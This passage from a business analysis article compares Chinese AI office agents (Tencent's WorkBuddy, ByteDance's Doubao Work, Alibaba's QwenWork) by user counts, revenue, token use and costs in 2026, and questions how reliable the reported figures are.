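While evidence on shopping remained thin, the companies turned to uses at work. Alibaba changed direction most visibly. According to 王, it began 2026 by spending heavily on the Qwen app to win the gateway. By the end of March it had set up a business group focused on selling tokens, or paid use of its models. It concentrated on a few valuable uses such as office work in the second quarter, then on its own chips in the third.

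An office agent works on documents, spreadsheets and research, often for minutes or hours at a time. Tencent gathered several internal products under the brand WorkBuddy, Alibaba did the same with QwenWork, and ByteDance with Doubao Work. 吕 (2026), in *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期*, described the change as a shift from competing to be users' gateway for chat to competing to be their gateway for work.

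Tencent and ByteDance both announced figures on 18 November. Two weeks later, 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) published QuestMobile's monthly counts for October.

| Product | Daily users, from the company | Monthly users in October, from QuestMobile | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy, Tencent | Over 10 million | 36.7 million | Over $500 million a year, based on one week |
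| Doubao Work, ByteDance | Over 8 million | 19.3 million | Over 2 billion yuan a year from business customers |
| QwenWork, Alibaba | – | 46.7 million | Part of a unit with 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter |

QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of office AI, 84% more than in July. QwenWork had the most, but a monthly count includes people who tried it only once. Doubao Work's daily users were about 40% of its monthly users and WorkBuddy's about 27%, if the company and tracker figures are comparable.

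Tencent's $500 million revenue figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the company multiplied one week's sales, about $9.6 million, by 52. A promotion or a few large payments could inflate a single week's sales. 吕 pointed out that the shortest sensible period is normally a month, and that a quarter is more reliable. Lau also said that WorkBuddy's revenue in the September quarter was more than five times that of the previous quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). That comparison is better evidence of fast growth, but it doesn't show how large the revenue was.

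Doubao Work reached 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue within three months, helped by customers of Lark, ByteDance's workplace software. Lark already had more than 3 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue in 2025. 财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) judged Doubao Work stronger commercially than WorkBuddy, although WorkBuddy's annualised figure is higher, at about 3.4 billion yuan. This judgment may rest on continuing contracts with companies being steadier than one week's sales.

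WorkBuddy's token use suggests that people were giving it substantial tasks. In early November they used more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million per daily user, which few people would reach by asking short questions. The daily total averages 69 billion tokens a minute, more than ByteDance's peak minute on Gala night. It does not measure useful work, because long agent tasks can waste tokens on failed attempts.

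The research firm Analysys also found frequent use in a survey of 1,200 people who used office agents. Of these, 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months. Among those who relied mainly on WorkBuddy, 92% were frequent users, as were 88% of those who relied mainly on QwenWork. But people naturally use their main tool often, and the survey excluded anyone who did not use an office agent. The results suggest that these products can become habits, but do not show that most workers already used them habitually.

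WorkBuddy and Doubao Work were also much smaller than the consumer apps. Together they had around 18 million daily users, assuming nobody used both, which was less than a tenth of Doubao's total. According to 财新网, the companies saw office work as a way to take AI from white-collar staff to a wider public. By November, some people were using agents every day, mainly for office work.

### Why work may suit agents better than milk tea

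Even a perfect agent saves little time on ordering a drink, which takes a minute or two by hand, but it could save more on a market report, which can take a day to prepare. 字母榜's *今年双11，AI开始教商家“打仗”了* (2026) described Liu Xianglong, a shoe seller with ten shops and annual sales of nearly 100 million yuan. He had used QwenWork for two and a half months for market research, product pictures and daily operations. A month before Singles' Day, he asked it what to do each day until then.

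The article reads like a promotion for QwenWork, but the tasks in it are plausible. They recur, they take time, and Liu can check the results before using them. He also stands to gain or lose money depending on how good the results are, so he is more likely than a tea drinker to pay for help.

Direct payment also lets office customers cover the cost of the computing they use, whereas a shopping assistant has to fund every request from the commission on a few orders. About half of the businesses that pay for office agents have a basic subscription with extra charges for heavy use, according to a report by the research firm iiMedia that 吕 cited. Under these plans, customers who cost more to serve also pay more.

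WorkBuddy's sales are a partial exception to Lau's view that consumer subscriptions were not really a source of income in China. The product spread first among individuals, who then got their employers interested, so some of its revenue probably comes from people paying for themselves. They may pay for something that helps them earn a living, even if they would not pay for a chatbot.

Office agents also need less access to rival platforms. An agent can edit a spreadsheet on someone's computer without permission from Meituan or WeChat. The advantage is smaller for merchants, because their sales data sit in separate systems run by Taobao, Douyin and others. 字母榜 called this separation the first obstacle to using AI across a business. In October, Alibaba introduced a version of QwenWork that connects to merchants' data on its own platforms, Taobao and Tmall.

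Online sellers already made up 20% of QwenWork's paying users before that version existed, according to a company figure that 象先志 cited. Several other merchants complained to 饶 that the AI tools on shopping platforms produced distorted pictures and text they could not use, and that some features cost extra.

Another Alibaba product, Accio, suggests that few users may pay. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reported that more than 10 million small businesses used Accio but only 100,000, or about 1%, paid for it, although that number had doubled in a quarter. One user 新华网 met, Zhang Qianchao, used more than 80 Accio agents to run a one-person business selling custom baseball caps abroad and was handling over 20 orders from brands.

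Mistakes at work can also be harder to catch than a wrong drink order, which the customer notices on delivery. A wrong figure in a sales report may go unnoticed until someone has acted on it. People who have to check everything an agent produces will save less time than they hoped.

Discounts soon appeared here too. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that a livestreaming star sold 100,000 monthly QwenWork memberships in half an hour for 0.01 yuan each, or 1,000 yuan in total. Each membership included about 20 million tokens, which WorkBuddy's average user would use in two days. One buyer, Zhang Ji, worked at a tobacco company in Shandong and had used Qwen for work documents since May. She had also used it to plan a family trip to Singapore, and had tried Doubao and DeepSeek. Because she already found Qwen useful before the offer, she was a better prospect than someone who came for free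 tea. Alibaba would learn more when she and the other buyers had to decide whether to renew at full price.

### What the assistants cost

Alibaba reports the finances of its assistants within AI Labs and Applications, a unit it created in the June quarter by combining its model laboratories, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork. In the September quarter, the unit's revenue rose 51% from a year earlier to 4.435 billion yuan, mainly because of demand for agent products. The unit lost 10.503 billion yuan before interest, tax and certain other items.

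The loss was three times as large as a year earlier, though down from about 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter. Alibaba blamed its investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app, according to 饶. Over the two quarters the unit lost about 24 billion yuan, roughly eight times what Alibaba had pledged for the Spring Festival giveaway. Winning users cost far less than developing the models and serving people afterwards.

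The loss covers research as well as the app, so it does not show what one Qwen user costs. But even a tenth of it, spread over the 167 million people who used Qwen in May, would be about 2 yuan per person per month, the same as the computing cost assumed in the earlier illustration. More frequent use would raise the cost and would help Alibaba only if enough of that use led to purchases or subscriptions.

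Alibaba's shopping business showed little sign of such a gain. Its income from merchants' advertising and related services in China fell by 7% in the June quarter and 5% in the September quarter. Excluding a support programme for merchants, it would have grown by 1% in each. Revenue from rapid delivery rose by 22% in the September quarter, but Alibaba credited this mainly to its grocery chain, Freshippo. Qwen had not produced a visible jump in income, though it may have protected sales that would otherwise have gone to a rival, an effect that would not be visible in these accounts.

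Alibaba was making money from AI by selling computing to other businesses. Its cloud and chip unit earned a profit of 8.8 billion yuan on the same measure and took in 17.9 billion yuan in revenue from AI products. Most of the group's profit still came from shopping, which helped pay for everything else. 王 reported that Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment that quarter, mostly on computing equipment, and that Tencent spent 65.1 billion. This spending supports cloud customers and office agents as well as consumer assistants.

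Tencent and ByteDance gave revenue figures for their office agents on 18 November, but those figures don't show whether WorkBuddy or Doubao Work covers its costs. WorkBuddy's 100 trillion tokens a day must be expensive to supply, even with cheap models. Its annualised revenue was equivalent to about 9 million yuan a day, or roughly 0.09 yuan per million tokens. Tencent's managers told investors that the company's finances would improve markedly in 2028, after two years of heavy investment, and Alibaba expected to stop consuming cash in the second half of 2028.
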